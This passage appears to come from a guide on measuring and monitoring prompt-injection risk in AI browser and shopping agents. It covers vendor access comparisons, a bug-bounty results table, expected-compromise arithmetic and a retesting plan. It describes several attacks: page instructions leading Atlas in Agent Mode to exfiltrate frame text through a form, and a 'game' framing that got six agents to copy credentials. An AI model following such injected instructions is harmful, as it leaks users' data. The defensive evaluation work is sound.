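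| Agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
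| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The last column comes from a deliberately simple test in which the user told the agent to do whatever the page specified. A "yes" shows that the agent can act on a page's instructions, not that it would do so against its user's wishes. A "no" is also weak evidence. The researchers recorded a "yes" if they saw a behaviour once, and a "no" if they didn't see it in at least three attempts. An agent that shows a behaviour in 20 percent of independent attempts has about an even chance of not showing it in three.

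The researchers completed a data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. When the user asked for a summary of a page, instructions on the page led the agent to include text from a frame from another site. The agent then entered the summary into a form that sent it to the researchers' server. A frame could also steal text from the page around it, as a hostile advertisement in an online shop might.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access that such a theft requires, so the only barrier was the model's resistance to injection. The researchers did not find an injection that worked on these products, but they were not trying to develop sophisticated ones. They did get Claude for Chrome to alter a page on instructions from another site's frame, but only after the user had confirmed the action.

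The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection attack, and Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's developers had not replied by publication. OpenAI's objection is reasonable for estimating how often users will lose data, but the finding about access is useful without a success rate because it shows how much a successful injection could reach. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise people to avoid these browsers for now.

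Settings also matter. The researchers had switched on Claude for Chrome's "Act without asking" mode, which lets it carry out its plans without confirmation. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a different flaw in the same product, found by Manifold Security, that let another browser extension fake a user's click and make Claude read the user's email. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical in "Act without asking" mode. The flaw was in the software around the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed it.

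Vendors' fixes also need testing. In June 2026, the security company LayerX reported that it had persuaded six AI browsers and extensions that they were playing a game, and that all six then copied login credentials from a harmless test file. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) relays LayerX's account of the vendors' responses: OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting, three smaller companies did not answer, and Anthropic released a patch that LayerX says failed. An independent retest would be useful because LayerX is the only source for both the attack and the failed patch.

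### What live bug bounties add

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the faults they find. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic worked with Gray Swan on a one-week bounty for prompt injections. Expert attackers competed for a pool of prizes across 11 new scenarios (four in tool use, four in coding and three in computer use). They did not know which model they were attacking, and each could submit at most one successful attack per scenario per model.

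That last rule removes the incentive to submit many versions of a working attack, a practice that may have inflated the rates in an earlier competition. It can also lower the rate, because people who succeed have to move on to scenarios they have not yet broken.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% |
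| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% |

The worst result for any model was 14.29 percent. The Claude models ran without the extra protections that Anthropic's products use, while the other companies' models ran as their customers receive them, possibly with safeguards. This makes the Claude models' lead more convincing. Anthropic describes its results as a lower bound on how robust its deployed systems are. That holds for attacks on the model, but a product can add flaws of its own, like the one Manifold found, and the bound doesn't cover those.

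The bounty had no browser scenarios, so its results are limited evidence about a shopping agent. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 tied in the bounty, but in Anthropic's own browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded about 34 times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Sonnet 5. A developer who used the bounty to choose between them for a web agent would have missed this difference.

A bounty brings in new attackers with a reason to try hard, so it is a good test of whether the evaluator's own attacks were too weak. But the organizers design the scenarios, so the results cannot be used to estimate how many hostile pages an agent will meet in a month.

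### From exposures to compromises

With a figure for exposure, the developer can turn an attack success rate into an expected number of compromises:

compromises = tasks × pages per task × share of pages that are hostile × success rate per exposure

Suppose users give the shopping agent one million tasks, the agent reads 20 pages per task, and 1 page in 10,000 is hostile. The agent then reads 20 million pages and meets 2,000 hostile ones. If 0.5 percent of those exposures succeed, there will be 10 compromises:

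1,000,000 × 20 × 1/10,000 × 0.005 = 10

The 0.5 percent rate is lower than the 3 percent in the agent's own test because most hostile pages were not written to target this agent. The 0.5 percent is also an average over the ways people use the product. For example, the rate might be 0.2 percent for the 80 percent of tasks in which the agent asks before acting, and 1.7 percent for the rest. If half of all tasks ran without confirmation, the average would rise to 0.95 percent and the expected number of compromises to 19, even if the agent and the web stayed the same.

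The measured prevalence is one page in 124,000, much lower than 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the agent would encounter about 160 injections and be compromised about once, and most of the injections would be pranks or requests not to copy the page. But Common Crawl counts each page once, while the calculation depends on the share of *visits* that reach a hostile page. A rarely visited page counts as much in the archive as the product page for a best-selling kettle, which agents may read thousands of times a day.

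An attacker has every reason to choose the kettle. Suppose one hostile review appears on a product page that the agent reads in 10,000 of the million tasks:

| Situation | Exposures | Success rate | Compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile pages spread evenly | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 |
| One review on the popular page, same success rate | 10,000 more | 0.5% | 50 more |
| The same review, after practice on a copy of the agent | 10,000 more | 10% | 1,000 more |

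One additional hostile page has increased the total from 10 compromises to 1,010. A new crawl of the web would show almost no change, because the number of hostile pages has risen by only one. The developer should therefore calculate exposure separately for the most visited pages and use the web-wide average to describe the background level.

Compromises can also come in clusters, which the expected number doesn't show. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the injections. If many pages carry the same text, an agent that resists it once will probably resist it on nearly all of them, while an agent that follows it may do so on hundreds of pages in the same week.

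### Why few reported incidents prove little

Suppose the developer receives one confirmed report of a compromise in those million tasks. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Exposures | Success rate | Share of compromises reported | Compromises | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attacks | 200 | 0.5% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Good safeguards | 2,000 | 0.05% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Poor detection | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 10 | 1 |

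If the agent has faced few attacks, it may fail badly once attackers start targeting it. If its safeguards are good, it will probably withstand more attacks of the same kind. If detection is poor, nine people have already lost money or data without anyone knowing.

The developer can separate these explanations by measuring each factor. It can estimate exposures by searching stored copies of the pages the agent read, and the success rate by replaying the hostile pages in a closed copy of the shop. To test detection, it can put harmless instructions on pages it owns, send test accounts there, and measure what share of the successful injections its monitoring catches. If monitoring catches a quarter of them, one real detection suggests about four compromises. This test doesn't measure how often users notice and complain, because no real user is involved.

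Checking tasks at random is a poor way to find rare compromises. If 10 tasks in a million were compromised, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one. Reviewers should start with tasks in which the agent met a suspected injection, typed personal data into an unfamiliar site or bought something the user later returned.

### Retesting after release

Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem that can be solved once and for all. A developer therefore needs a routine for updating the claim about the agent while the agent is in use. For the shopping agent, this routine could have four parts.

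For each task, the harness logs the pages the agent received, its actions, the model and safeguard versions, and whether the user had turned off confirmations. An automatic search for suspicious text runs after the task ends. Because no user is waiting, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but does not interrupt a purchase. At 20 million pages, even a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 200,000 false alarms, so the developer needs to filter in stages, as Google did, before people review anything. The log will contain addresses and shopping habits, so the developer should remove personal details where possible and delete old records on a fixed schedule.

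**Evaluators can turn incidents into test scenarios.** When a real review misleads the agent, the evaluator saves the page as the agent saw it and rebuilds it in the replica shop. The evaluator first checks whether the agent fails again there, then varies the product, the wording and the position of the review, because a patch may block only the original text. The test set should also include near misses, such as a run in which the agent opened a reviewer's link but stopped before typing the address.

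**The evaluator should keep a hidden test set** by giving the developers some of the new scenarios for training and withholding the rest. All variants of one incident should go in the same set, so that the developers don't train on near copies of the hidden scenarios. If the attack success rate falls from 10 percent to zero on the shared scenarios but only to 8 percent on the hidden ones, the agent has mostly learned the examples. The developers should see only the overall hidden score, and the evaluator should replace some of the scenarios regularly, because repeated tuning against even a single number can fit the agent to the set. An automated attacker like the one OpenAI trained can supply new scenarios between incidents.

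**State what triggers a retest.** The shopping agent's claim already expires on a fixed date and after certain changes to the product. Evidence from real use adds further reasons to retest:

| Trigger | What to run |
|---|---|
| A new model, safeguard or default setting | A new attack search, plus the hidden set |
| New access, such as reading other tabs | New scenarios that use it, before release |
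| A patch for a reported attack | The original attack and new variants of it |
| A confirmed compromise unlike any scenario | New scenarios at once, with the claim suspended for the affected shops |
| Exposures double within a month | A new search based on the pages in the log |
| More compromises than the claim predicts | The whole attack test |

An update can give an agent new access with little warning. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's early experiments, Chrome with Gemini could not type into web pages, but an update added this ability before they had finished. An outside evaluator should therefore record the product's version on every day of testing and repeat a few basic access checks at the end.

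The threshold for the last trigger in the table has to allow for chance. If the claim predicts 10 compromises per million tasks and they occur independently, 16 or more will happen about 5 percent of the time even when the prediction is right. The threshold also has to match what the developer can detect. If monitoring catches only a quarter of compromises, the expected number is 2.5 detections per million tasks, and six or more would be unusual enough to justify a full retest.
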